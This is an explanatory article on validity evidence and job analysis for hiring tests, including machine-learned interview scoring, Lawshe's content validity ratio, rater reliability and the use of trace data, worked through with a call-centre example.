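# Content Relevance and Job Analysis for Machine-Learned Hiring Predictors

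## Hiring tests, job requirements and the kinds of validity evidence

Few employers can watch an applicant do a job before hiring, so they rely on substitutes such as application forms, written tests, interviews and trial tasks. Psychologists who study hiring use the term *selection procedure* for any test, interview, form or score an employer uses to decide whom to hire or promote. The traditional defence of a hiring test is that its questions match the work. *Content relevance* is the degree to which a procedure's content and scoring match the tasks or requirements of the job. The evidence for it comes from a *job analysis*, a systematic study of a job's tasks and what a worker needs to perform them.

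Employers now also score applicants with machine-learned models, meaning software whose scoring rule is fitted statistically to past examples. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, describe tools that draw on online games, video interviews, résumés and social media. Much of the appeal is speed. The paper mentions one employer that received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs, and reading each for one minute would take more than 1,000 staff days. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review the newest systems, which also search for candidates, rank them, support interviews and pass cases on to a recruiter.

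### A call-centre agent, assessed two ways

A call-centre agent at a telephone company answers calls, finds customers' accounts, explains charges, calms angry customers, decides whether the refund rules apply and records what happened. The job takes knowledge of the rules, skill in explaining, the ability to follow rapid speech, and a lot of patience. Psychologists shorten "knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics" to *KSAOs*, and patience is one of the other characteristics. Not every KSAO is worth testing before hiring. If the company teaches its refund rules in the first week, it matters little whether applicants already know them.

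The company has a written complaint test with twenty items, each describing an unhappy customer and offering four replies. Experienced agents and supervisors agreed in advance on the best reply to each item, and the applicant earns a point for choosing it. The company also has a recorded interview, in which the applicant answers five questions on camera without a live interviewer and a model scores the recording from 0 to 100.

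Both scores are *predictors*, variables the company uses to forecast how an applicant will do in the job. The job outcome it wants to forecast is the *criterion*, such as a supervisor's rating after six months, the share of complaints an agent settles in one call, or whether the agent is still there after a year. An agent who hurries callers off the line may do very well on calls per hour but poorly in customers' eyes, so choosing a criterion involves judging what good work is.

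### Reliability, correlation and what 0.3 buys

A score is of little use if it changes for no good reason. *Reliability* is the consistency of scores across repetitions that should make no difference, such as another day, an equivalent set of questions or a different rater. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the complaint test, the company could give the same people two equivalent versions a week apart and see how well the results agree. For the interview model, the useful check is whether the same person gets a similar score when interviewed again a week later, since most such software will return the same score for the same recording every time.

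Agreement of this sort, and the relation between a predictor and a criterion, is usually expressed by the *correlation coefficient*, r. To compute it, convert each person's test score and job rating into standard scores (distances from the average, counted in standard deviations), multiply the two for each person, and average the products:

r = (1/n) × Σ (standard test score × standard job rating)

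The correlation, r, lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. With r = 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the job. Test scores then account for 0.3 squared, or 9%, of the variance in job performance.

Nine per cent sounds like almost nothing. An *expectancy table*, which gives the share of people at each score level who would succeed, is a fairer way to judge it. Suppose that half of all applicants would make satisfactory agents and that test scores and job performance jointly follow a normal distribution. A correlation of 0.3 then implies these shares:

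| Score on the complaint test | Share who would be satisfactory agents |
|---|---|
| Top fifth | 67% |
| Second fifth | 57% |
| Middle fifth | 50% |
| Fourth fifth | 43% |
| Bottom fifth | 33% |

With 500 applicants for 100 places, a company that hires at random gets about 50 satisfactory agents. A company that hires the top fifth gets about 67, but it also hires 33 people who do not work out and rejects about 183 who would have been satisfactory.

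The gain also depends on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who would succeed if hired without the test, and the selection ratio, which is the share the employer hires. *Taylor Russell Tables*, a piece of statistical code, estimates the gain from these two numbers and the correlation. With r still at 0.3 and half the applicants suitable, hiring the top half gives a success rate of 60%, while hiring the top twentieth gives 74%. If 80% of applicants would succeed without the test, hiring the top fifth raises the rate only to 90%.

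Even a much stronger predictor makes many mistakes. Teaching slides from the University of Oklahoma give an example of 250 people with scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. The cut-off admits 108 people, of whom 85 (79%) succeed, compared with 51% of the whole group. The other 23 fail, and the cut-off rejects 43 people who would have succeeded.

Unreliable measurement and *range restriction* both tend to make an observed correlation smaller than the relation an employer cares about. If true skill with complaints and true job performance correlated at 0.5, the observed correlation between a test with reliability 0.8 and supervisor ratings with reliability 0.5 would be about 0.32 (0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5)). Range restriction occurs because a sample of current agents leaves out the people the company rejected, so the scores vary less and the correlation shrinks.

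Researchers correct for both, but the corrections are disputed. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier summaries had corrected far too much for range restriction. About 80% of the underlying studies tested current employees, among whom restriction is usually small, but researchers had corrected those studies with factors taken from studies of applicants. The revised estimates were 0.20 lower for cognitive ability tests and 0.21 lower for work samples, in which applicants perform part of the job. Structured interviews, which use planned questions and scoring, now had the highest average estimate.

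Sackett and colleagues also averaged the corrected correlations for every combination of one to five common predictors and got 0.47, compared with 0.51 using the older figures. Procedures specific to a job, such as work samples and job knowledge tests, tended to do better than general measures of ability or personality, which gives some support to the old practice of basing a test on the content of the job. The comparison covers only traditional predictors because no comparable body of results existed for machine-scored interviews.

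### What validity means

The main American reference on test validity is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes it together with the American Psychological Association (APA) and a body for testing specialists, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition, from 2014, defines validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. On this definition validity is not a property of the test itself, and the *Standards* calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

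The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study work, applies the same conception to hiring. It revised its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) to align with the 2014 Standards. In a statement on artificial intelligence, SIOP (2022) clarified that the Principles also cover machine-learned procedures, including those that evaluate voice and facial characteristics. SIOP lists five minimum criteria there: scores should be fair, predict job performance or another relevant outcome, and be consistent on reassessment; content and scoring should relate clearly to the job; and developers should document every step.

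Under this definition, a high score on the complaint test might support the interpretation "this person will handle complaints well" when the company is hiring an agent, but not when it is promoting that agent to team leader. To use the test for promotion, the company needs evidence for that use. Strong evidence on one point also does not make up for missing evidence on another. According to AERA, APA and NCME, a strong correlation between an employment test and a criterion is ordinarily not enough to justify the test. An employer should also ask whether the criterion is meaningful, whether the materials suit the full range of applicants, and whether the interpretation holds across groups.

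Interpretations usually fail because a score reflects things that do not matter to the job (*contamination*) or misses things that do (*deficiency*). Most tests have some of each, and the practical issue is whether there is enough of either to change what a score means.

The developer is responsible for supplying evidence for the uses it intends, and the employer for judging that evidence in its own setting. Secret scoring makes the evidence harder to judge. NCME's *Testing Standards*, a web page about the 2014 revision, already notes the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them. The three bodies announced a committee for a new revision in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and the programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a first joint session on the revision for 10 April. AERA and NCME gave part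 of a later session to workplace testing.

### Four kinds of evidence for the complaint test

In current usage, validity is a single judgement that draws on several kinds of evidence. Older textbooks described content validity and predictive validity as separate properties, so that a test could have one and lack the other.

*Evidence from content* comes from comparing the test with the job. The company asks *subject matter experts*, people who know the job well and are usually workers or supervisors, which tasks matter most. They then check whether agents really get the complaint in each of the twenty items, and whether the reply scored as correct is the one a good agent would give. The experts might find nine items about billing and none about cancelled contracts, although cancellations make up a third of the difficult calls. This kind of gap is called deficiency. They might also find contamination,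 such as legal vocabulary that no caller uses and that would count against applicants who learned English late. They should also notice that the test has people read and choose replies, while the job has them listen and talk. The company can gather this evidence before any applicant takes the test because it doesn't require scores.

Evidence based on *relations to other variables* uses test scores. Its most familiar form is *criterion-related evidence*, a measured relation between scores and a job outcome. In a predictive study, the company tests applicants and compares their scores with ratings it collects months later. In a concurrent study, it tests current agents, whose ratings it already has. This is quicker, but current agents have more experience than applicants and less reason to try hard on the test. Small employers also have too few agents for a precise estimate. With 30 agents,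 an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.6. A small employer may learn more from a good summary of studies of similar tests in similar jobs than from its own data.

Correlations with other tests help show what the score measures. Scores on the complaint test should correlate with another measure of the same skill, such as a role-play with an actor as the angry customer (*convergent evidence*), and less with measures of something else, such as reading comprehension (*discriminant evidence*). If the test correlated at 0.7 with reading comprehension and 0.2 with the role-play, it would mainly be measuring reading comprehension.

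Another kind of evidence is *internal structure*, the pattern of relations among the items. If the company reports one overall score for handling complaints, people who do well on some items should tend to do well on the others. If it reports separate scores for calming customers and for applying rules, the items should fall into two groups matching those two skills. The company can also check single items for fairness by comparing applicants from different groups who have the same overall score. If one group still does worse on an item, the item needs a closer look, because it may contain an irrelevant difficulty or may measure a real part of the skill that the other items miss.

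The last kind, *response process*, concerns how people arrive at their answers. The company could ask a few applicants to think aloud as they work. This might show that they weigh the customer's problem against what an agent may offer, or that they skip the complaint and choose the longest and politest reply because they have noticed it is nearly always right. This kind of evidence also covers how human scorers reason. For example, a supervisor who marks written replies should apply the agreed criteria and not reward neat handwriting.

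Which of the four kinds of evidence an employer needs depends on what it claims. It doesn't need to prove that the items sample the job to claim that a test predicts supervisor ratings, and it doesn't need a correlation to claim that a test samples the complaints agents deal with. Employers usually want to claim that the test samples the job and therefore predicts performance in it, which requires both kinds of evidence. AERA, APA and NCME hold that a lower pass rate for one group does not by itself undermine an interpretation of test scores, but that it does when the cause turns out to be contamination or deficiency.

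### From a recording to a hiring decision

People wrote the complaint test's items and scoring key before anyone took the test, whereas the interview model's scoring rule is derived from data at a fairly late stage.

The process starts with the raw record, here a video file with five spoken answers. Software converts it into *features*, the numbers that the model takes as input. Tippins and colleagues give voice quality, facial features, word usage, word length and the use of personal pronouns as examples from video interviews. They place such data on a continuum from intentional responses to incidental material, such as facial movements, over which the applicant may have little control. A single interview can supply many features of both kinds.

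Next comes training. Suppose the developer has interviews with 1,000 people who went on to work as agents, together with a *training target* for each: the outcome or human rating that the model should reproduce. Supervisor ratings and sales figures are common targets. So are judgements about who is a "good" employee, and interim outcomes such as whether someone referred the applicant for further consideration. In the simplest case the model is a weighted sum,

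score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where the x's are features and a fitting procedure chooses the weights b to bring the scores as close as possible to the targets. The weights depend on what went with the target among those 1,000 people. Job relevance plays no part in this step unless the developer brings it in through the choice of features or target.

A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model will predict well. When there are more features than people, a weighted sum can often match every target exactly by exploiting coincidences that will not recur in new applicants. Developers therefore test the model on cases not used to fit it. With 1,000 people, they may hold back a random 20% as a *test set*, fit the model on 800 and predict the other 200. Or they may use *k-fold cross-validation*, in which they divide the 1,000 into, for example, five groups of 200, fit the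 model on four groups, predict the fifth, repeat until each group has been predicted once, and average the accuracy. Tippins and colleagues add that different algorithms often make very similar predictions, and that good data usually matter more than the choice of algorithm.

Accuracy on unseen cases is evidence only that the model reproduces its target for people like those in the data. If the target was a recruiter's decision to refer an applicant, accuracy shows that the model predicts such decisions, not that the decisions were right. Zhao and Wei likewise note in their review that a better result on a company's private records does not prove better hiring or better job performance. They also point out that clicks and applications, which recruitment platforms have in abundance, mix together who saw an advertisement, who wanted the job and who was qualified for it.

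The model gives each new applicant a score, such as 71. The company could invite the highest-scoring fifth to a second interview, reject everyone below 40, or show the score to a recruiter who also reads the application. These uses require the score to be accurate in different parts of its range. A model that identifies the strongest applicants well may be nearly useless for distinguishing applicants who score 35 from those who score 45, which matters if the company rejects everyone below 40.

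## How a job analysis ties a test to a job

The job analysis behind a content-based test is expensive. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) cites an older estimate that large organisations spent between $150,000 and $4 million a year on the work. American employers have a legal reason to do it, because the Uniform Guidelines, the federal rules on hiring tests, have set requirements for job analysis since 1978. Tippins and colleagues raise concerns about AI-based hiring tools, including whether they rest on a job analysis at all.

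In *Job Analysis*, Whetzel, Paullin and Dahlke divide the methods into two families. Inductive methods build up information about one job, while deductive methods apply a standard list of descriptors to every occupation. The telephone company wants a test for its own call-centre agents, so it would normally begin with an inductive analysis of their tasks.

### From a list of tasks to a test plan

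The job analyst sits beside agents while they take calls, interviews supervisors and reads the training manual. The analyst also asks for examples of calls that went unusually well or badly (the *critical incident technique*), which brings out things that people forget when they describe an ordinary day. The analyst then writes perhaps sixty task statements, each with an action, an object and a purpose, such as "explains a disputed charge from the billing record so that the customer understands the bill". "Provides good service" is too vague for a task statement, because two agents could both claim to do it and mean different things.

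Twenty-five agents then rate every task for importance and for frequency, on scales from 1 to 5. The analyst has to decide how to combine the two ratings. Suppose callers occasionally report a fallen telephone pole that is blocking a road. Agents rate handling these reports 5 for importance and 1 for frequency, a product of 5. They rate logging each caller's preferred language 2 and 5, a product of 10. Ranking tasks by the product would put logging the language above handling the emergency. The company instead keeps every task with an average importance of at least 3.5, however rare the task is.

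For each remaining task, the experts identify the KSAOs a person needs to do it well. They also define each KSAO, because a word like "patience" can mean many things. Here they define it as "keeps an even tone and lets callers finish, even when they repeat themselves". They also decide which KSAOs a new agent must have on the first day. They leave out knowledge of the refund rules, which the company teaches, but keep the skill of applying a written rule to a messy individual case, which takes much longer to learn.

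The experts then rate how far each task depends on each KSAO, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nobody could do the task without it). The linkage table for five of the tasks might look like this:

| Task | Importance | Knowledge of refund rules | Skill in explaining | Following rapid speech | Patience | Applying a rule to a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a disputed charge | 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
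| Calm an angry customer | 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Decide whether a refund is due | 4.4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Handle a request to cancel a contract | 4.3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Record the outcome of the call | 3.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Needed on the first day?* | | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A simple way to weight the KSAOs is to multiply each link by the importance of its task and add up the column. Skill in explaining gets

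4.5 × 3 + 4.7 × 2 + 4.4 × 1 + 4.3 × 3 + 3.9 × 1 = 44.1

The same sum gives 35 for following rapid speech, 32 for patience and 30 for applying a rule. A written test cannot measure how well someone follows rapid speech, so the company needs a separate listening exercise. Dividing the twenty written items among the other three abilities in proportion to their weights gives eight items on explaining, six on patience and six on applying rules. Other schemes would also work, as long as the company fixes the proportions before anyone writes an item and can show where they came from.

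This division is the core of the *test plan*, the document that sets out what the test will cover, in what proportions and in what format. The plan should also divide the items by subject. The existing test has no items on cancellations, but they make up a third of the difficult calls, so six or seven of the twenty items should deal with them.

Tippins and colleagues want employers to distinguish the characteristic a test measures from the technology used to measure it. Most formats can measure many characteristics, and a given characteristic can usually be measured in more than one format. So nobody can call video interviews or online games valid in general, and a company has to show which job-relevant characteristic its own version measures.

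The linkage table supports the statement that agents need patience, but it doesn't show that a multiple-choice item measures patience. An applicant may recognise the patient reply on paper and still snap at a caller. The argument from job to test depends on three judgements: that the task list describes the job, that the tasks require these KSAOs, and that the test items require them too. If any one of these is wrong, the argument fails.

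### Putting each item to a vote

Once the company has written its items, it asks a panel of experts to judge each one. The best-known method for tallying their judgments comes from C. H. Lawshe, an industrial psychologist who presented it at a small conference in 1974 and published it the next year. *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Wilson, Pan and Schumsky, 2012) recounts that civil rights law had recently extended content validation from school examinations to hiring. Lawshe feared that if psychologists could not agree on what counted as acceptable evidence, courts and enforcement agencies would decide for them.

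Each expert marks an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The *content validity ratio* is then

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ the number who chose "essential". The ratio is 1 when everyone calls the item essential, 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does. If three of ten experts call the item with the legal vocabulary essential, it gets (3 − 5)/5 = −0.40, and the company drops it. If eight of ten vote for an item about a technician who never turned up, it gets (8 − 5)/5 = 0.60.

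The item's 0.60 narrowly fails, because the minimum for ten experts in Lawshe's published table is 0.62. The minimum is meant to be high enough that experts who tossed coins, voting "essential" on heads, would reach it no more than 5% of the time. Ten coins give eight or more heads 5.5% of the time and nine or more 1.1% of the time.

Lawshe's colleague Lowell Schipper calculated the table, and neither left a record of how. Wilson and colleagues noticed that the minimum rises as panels shrink from forty experts to nine, but then falls from 0.78 for nine to 0.75 for eight. They suspected an error and recalculated the whole table. Two years later, *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) showed there had been no error. Because votes are whole numbers, a panel of eight needs seven votes (0.75) and a panel of nine needs eight (0.78), and similar small reversals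 occur throughout the table.

Ayre and Scally also worked out Schipper's method. For panels under ten he had used exact coin-toss probabilities. For larger panels he had used an approximation from the normal distribution,

minimum CVR = (z√N + 1) / N

with z = 1.645 for a one-tailed test at the 5% level. With ten experts this gives 0.62. The "+ 1" corrects for the use of a smooth curve to approximate whole votes, and Wilson and colleagues had left it out, which lowers the minimum to 0.52. They had also misread the output of a spreadsheet function, so that their exact counts came out one vote too low for every panel size. By coincidence, a two-tailed test without the correction also gives 0.62 for ten experts, which may be why they concluded that Lawshe had described his own test wrongly.

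For the item with eight votes, the choice of table decides the outcome:

| Table | Minimum ratio for ten experts | Votes needed | Item with eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawshe's original | 0.62 | 9 | Fails |
| Wilson and colleagues | 0.52 | 8 | Passes |
| Ayre and Scally, exact | 0.80 | 9 | Fails |

Ayre and Scally advise against using the 2012 values, and the arithmetic supports their advice. However, Alqahtani's (2026) documentation for *contentValidity*, a software package released in June 2026, still describes them as the corrected values. An employer should therefore report the number of votes for each item as well as whether it passed.

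Doing better than coin tosses is a low standard. By the exact table, a panel of forty needs only 26 "essential" votes, so an item can pass even if 14 experts don't consider it essential. The votes are also weaker evidence if the panelists wrote the items. And because the ratio is calculated for each item separately, it can't show what the test leaves out. All twenty items could get a perfect 1.0 on a test with no items about cancellations, so the company also needs the test plan.

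The method assumes that an expert can see how an item relates to the work. An agent can do this easily enough for an item about an angry customer, but it is much harder to do for the numerical features in the interview model.

### How far to trust the experts

Dierdorff and Wilson combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies of job analysis, mainly to find out whether different raters of the same job rank its activities in the same way. The average interrater reliability was .77 for specific tasks, such as "cleans teeth using a water-pick", and .61 for general work activities, such as "estimating quantity" or "supervising the work of others". Raters were at best moderately consistent over time, with a reliability of .69 when they repeated the exercise an average of six and a half weeks later.

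The .77 flatters small panels, because it comes from studies with very different numbers of raters. Averaging over more people cancels out more of their individual quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.2, five raters together reach 0.56 and twenty-five reach 0.86. Dierdorff and Wilson used the formula to put the studies on a common footing. For ratings of 100 tasks they got these averages:

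| Who rates the tasks | 5 raters | 15 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job holders | .39 | .54 | .61 |
| Supervisors, trainers and other senior experts | .49 | .72 | .80 |
| Professional job analysts | .76 | .87 | .91 |

On these figures five trained analysts are more consistent than twenty-five agents. I would not lean on this too hard — 

the analysts' row comes from only ten estimates covering 162 raters, and the senior experts' row from nine covering 77. Analysts who share a training and a method may also agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with the job. The formula itself treats raters as interchangeable, which agents often are not. Someone on the night shift may handle more faults and fewer cancellations than a colleague on days, and both may be describing their own work correctly.

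Dierdorff and Wilson left KSAOs out of their analysis. An observer can watch an agent explain a charge, but an expert has to infer that the job requires patience. *Effects of Descriptor Specificity and Observability on Incumbent Work Analysis Ratings* (Dierdorff and Morgeson, 2009) analyzed importance ratings of tasks, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and traits from 47,137 job holders in more than 300 occupations. When a descriptor was vague and hard to observe, as traits are, more of the variation came from the peculiarities of individual raters, and reliability fell. The patience column in the linkage table therefore deserves less confidence than the list of tasks on the left.

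Raters can also agree on ratings that are wrong. Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, listed sixteen ways this and other errors might arise. Some are social. Agents who suspect that the ratings will affect their pay grade have a reason to make the job sound demanding, and people in a group discussion drift towards the view of the most senior person present. Others are cognitive. A rater facing sixty tasks on several scales gets tired, or lets a general impression that the job is hard influence every answer. Inflation of this kind can leave agreement unchanged or even increase it, since everyone's ratings move in the same direction.

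The company can check some of this against records. Call logs show how often customers ask to cancel, but importance is harder to check than frequency, and logs don't record how much patience a job takes. Including a few invented tasks in the questionnaire will expose raters who tick everything. Breaking the job into parts also seems to help. In *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a study from Virginia Tech, detailed ratings of job behaviour came closer to an external job analysis than shorter, more holistic ratings did.

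### Competency lists and O*NET

Many employers skip most of these steps and start from a *competency model*, a ready-made list of broad qualities, such as "customer focus", "resilience" or "communication", that a company wants to see across many jobs. Such a list is quick to use and gives managers a common vocabulary. But nearly everyone will agree that communication matters in nearly every job, and this agreement does little to help a test developer choose test items. Communication in a call centre means explaining a bill aloud to an annoyed customer, while in a laboratory it may mean writing a clear report, so an item that suits one job may be useless for the other.

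Dierdorff and Wilson warned that the move towards more abstract descriptors in competency models and O*NET could reduce agreement among raters. O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations. It describes each occupation by its tasks and rates it on standard lists of knowledge, skills, abilities, interests and other characteristics. An employer can use these common scales to compare the job of a call-centre agent with that of a bank teller or a nurse, which isn't possible with a task list from one company.

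O*NET describes occupations, but a company hires for a specific job. "Customer service representative" includes people who rebook flights, explain insurance policies and sell broadband, and the ratings describe a sort of average across them. They can't show that this company teaches its refund rules in the first week, or that cancellations make up a third of its difficult calls. The ratings may also be some years old. O*NET works well as a checklist for things the company's own experts forgot, and a small employer with six agents may have little better. But it leaves most questions about the job at a specific company unanswered when it is the only evidence for a test's content.

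### Job analysis by machine

Because surveys are expensive, researchers have tried to predict the experts' ratings from text. In *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing Approach*, Putka, Oswald and colleagues (2023) used O*NET data on 963 occupations. They predicted each occupation's ratings on 126 KSAOs, including vocational interests, from its description and task statements. They used a form of regression that condenses many word variables into a few combinations and gives many words no weight.

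Tested on occupations outside the training data, the predictions correlated with the experts' ratings as follows, on average:

| Type of rating | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | .74 |
| Skills | .80 |
| Abilities | .75 |
| Interests | .84 |

These figures are high for such a simple input. The words with the most weight also made sense for the KSAOs they predicted, although *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing Approach* says in a note that this judgement was somewhat subjective and was made by some of the paper's authors. The researchers then applied the models to 229 occupations in a large organisation and again got meaningful results.

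A correlation of .80 with experts' ratings means that the model puts occupations in much the same order as the experts do, rating accountants higher than hairdressers on mathematics, for example. That is useful to an organisation with hundreds of jobs to sort. It is less useful to the telephone company, which wants to know what its own agents need, perhaps compared with agents on its sales line. Those two jobs differ far less than the occupations that produced the correlation.

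A correlation also ignores the level of the ratings. If the right ratings for three jobs are 1, 2 and 3 and the experts give 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1.0 even though every rating is a point too high. A model that learns from inflated ratings will reproduce the inflation and still correlate highly with them. Some of the agreement also arises because the model and the experts work partly from the same text. Trained analysts supply O*NET's skill and ability ratings after reading written material about the occupation, including its tasks. If that material omits something every agent knows, both the model and the experts will miss it.

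A further complication in comparing whole profiles is that even unrelated jobs have similar ones. Almost every job needs people to understand speech, for example, and very few need them to sprint. When Putka and colleagues matched the organisation's jobs to O*NET occupations with similar duties, they found that the profiles of unmatched occupations also correlated fairly highly.

Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, present six applications of machine learning in hiring. In the sixth, they trained a model to extract knowledge and skill requirements from job descriptions, and it did so about as well as human judges. The paper describes this as one component that could make job analysis more efficient, but does not call it a replacement. That caution seems right, because a job description is often old or written as an advertisement.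 Even a model that read it perfectly would recover only what the company wrote down, which may differ from what agents do.

Newer methods use AI for more than predicting ratings. Whetzel and colleagues describe an eight-stage job analysis with AI support, from planning to maintenance, in which people remain responsible for understanding the context, detecting bias and keeping the method rigorous. A language model can already draft sixty task statements from call transcripts, suggest KSAOs and fill in a linkage table within minutes. The drafts will look plausible, and tired experts may approve them without scrutiny. A better check would be to have some of the agents who handle the calls write and rate tasks before they see the draft, then compare the two versions.

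A job analysis can also be circular. Suppose the company has one language model write the task list, derive the KSAOs, write the test items and then rate the items as essential. The match between test and job would be excellent but nearly worthless as evidence, because the same model produced both sides of the comparison. Content evidence is useful only if the description of the job is independent of the test.

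### Does matching the content improve prediction?

Even a careful job analysis may not help an employer choose tests that predict performance better. Murphy (2009), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things, but Validity Isn't One of Them*, argued that the match between test content and job content has little if any bearing on how well a test predicts performance. Murphy found little empirical support for such a link and gave a reason to expect none. Selection tests tend to correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call *positive manifold*. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test, for example, will usually do better than average on arithmetic and spatial puzzles too. If all of these tests also correlate positively with job performance, an employer who picks tests that don't match the job still gets much of the predictive benefit.

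A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Take eight ability tests, any two of which correlate at 0.5. A job analysis picks out four of them as relevant, but the employer uses the other four. The correlation between the total scores on the two sets is

r = (16 × 0.5) / (4 + 12 × 0.5) = 0.8

If the relevant set correlates at 0.40 with job performance, the irrelevant set will correlate with performance at 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, even if its only connection with the job is what it shares with the relevant set. The job analysis has then raised the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.40.

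The result depends heavily on how strongly the tests correlate with each other. If that correlation is only 0.1, the two sets correlate at about 0.31, and the irrelevant set correlates with performance at about 0.12. Murphy's argument is therefore strongest for batteries of general ability tests. It is much weaker for measures that overlap little, such as a typing test and a measure of patience, because an employer who chooses the wrong one could lose most of the ability to predict performance.

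Murphy objected to treating a comparison between a test and a job as evidence that the test predicts job performance, but did not conclude that employers should stop making the comparison. It makes a test more acceptable to applicants, easier to defend in court and more transparent in its development.

Twelve commentaries followed. In *"Content" Still Belongs With "Validity"*, Tonowski agreed that Murphy's central claim was important but raised several objections. One was that Murphy had separated job-relatedness from validity in a way that fits neither ordinary psychological usage nor legal usage. Another was that in some settings the tests differ specifically in their content, so the whole testing strategy depends on choosing relevant content. Tonowski also argued that content matters to what a test measures, and so to validity in general.

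The last objection is that Murphy's case depends on how validity is defined. The case is strong if validity means only correlation with performance, but weaker under the broader definition in the current professional standards. The complaint item with legal vocabulary might well predict supervisor ratings, because people with large vocabularies tend to do well on all kinds of ability tests. The correlation would not reveal the contamination, but an experienced agent reading the item would probably notice it.

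Work samples and job knowledge tests predict well in Sackett and colleagues' later figures, which gives Murphy's critics some support. These results don't refute Murphy's argument, because a work sample differs from an ability test in format as well as in content. A direct test would hold the format constant and vary only how closely the content matches the job.

Murphy, replying to commentaries in *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?*, agreed that papers on content-oriented methods remain necessary and useful, partly because practitioners use those methods so often. Murphy also pointed out that "content validity" means many different things, both inside and outside the profession. Some of the dispute comes from these different meanings. An employer who says that a test "has content validity" may mean that experts approved the items, that the test samples the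 job, or that high scorers will do the job well. A job analysis bears on the first two much more directly than on the third.

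## Why text and trace data resist the usual checks

An agent who reviews an item from the complaint test knows what to look for, because somebody wrote the item to resemble an agent's work. Suppose that one of the applicants wrote an angry Facebook post about a late train two years ago. The telephone company didn't ask for the post, the applicant didn't write it for an employer, and no other applicant wrote about the same train. Nobody agreed in advance on what a good post would say. A model can still turn the post into numbers and use them in a hiring score.

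Records of this kind are *trace data*, which *You are what you click* (Landers, Auer and colleagues, 2022) describes as a usually incidental by-product of other digital activity. They have become very cheap to collect, because an ordinary phone can now record and send them while its owner does something else. But the usual checks on a hiring test start from a question that somebody designed, and the behaviour recorded in trace data was not an answer to one.

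### From deliberate answers to incidental data

On the continuum from intentional to incidental data that Tippins and colleagues use, the common sources fall roughly in this order:

| Record | What the applicant meant to do | What a model might also pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a test item | Choose the best answer | Time taken, changed answers |
| Résumé | Present a work history to employers | Names of past employers, length |
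| Words in a recorded interview | Answer the question | Use of "I", length of words |
| Clicks in an online game | Win the game | Pauses between clicks, path of the mouse |
| Social media posts | Talk to friends | Profanity, photos that other people added |
| Tone of voice | Usually nothing | Pitch, loudness |

Entries in the right-hand column are always more incidental than those in the middle column, so a single record can fall at several points on the continuum. For example, an applicant chooses what to say in an interview but rarely how many pronouns to use.

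The continuum also combines whether people acted on purpose with whether they were addressing an employer, which are separate questions. The paragraph about the train was deliberate but meant for friends, who knew that the writer exaggerates, so an employer without that context may misread it. Tone of voice reaches the employer directly, but the employer may penalise people for the timbre of their voice, which most can do little to change.

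Applicants don't produce all the data themselves. Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016), in *Social Media for Selection?*, cite a study in which other people's comments on a Facebook profile shaped observers' impressions more than the owner's own comments did. Companies will clean up a person's online reputation for a fee, and Tippins and colleagues worry that this could favour groups that know about such services and can afford them.

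### Question, answer, features, score

"The interview is job-related" can refer to the question, the answer, the features that software extracts from the recording, or the final score. Suppose the question is "Tell us about a time you calmed an angry customer." Experts would surely approve it. They could also judge the applicant's answer, which describes letting a caller finish and then correcting the bill. They could instead judge the extracted features, perhaps 5,000 numbers that include the average pitch, the seconds of silence and the count of the word "sorry", or the final score of 71.

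A panel's approval of an interview question does not extend to the features used to score the answers. A company could ask a question that every agent on the panel calls essential and then score applicants on vocal pitch alone, which none of them approved.

Relevant features can also produce a bad score. Suppose one feature counts the words an applicant spends explaining the solution, and the experts agree that explaining matters. If the best-rated agents in the training data happened to give short answers, the model will give the count a negative weight and penalise applicants for explaining. The experts would notice this only if they saw the weights. For models without simple weights, the most they can do is read a sample of whole answers and judge whether those with high scores are really better.

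A found record is even harder to review because no question prompted it. The experts have only the paragraph about the train, the features and the score, with no scoring key to compare the paragraph with.

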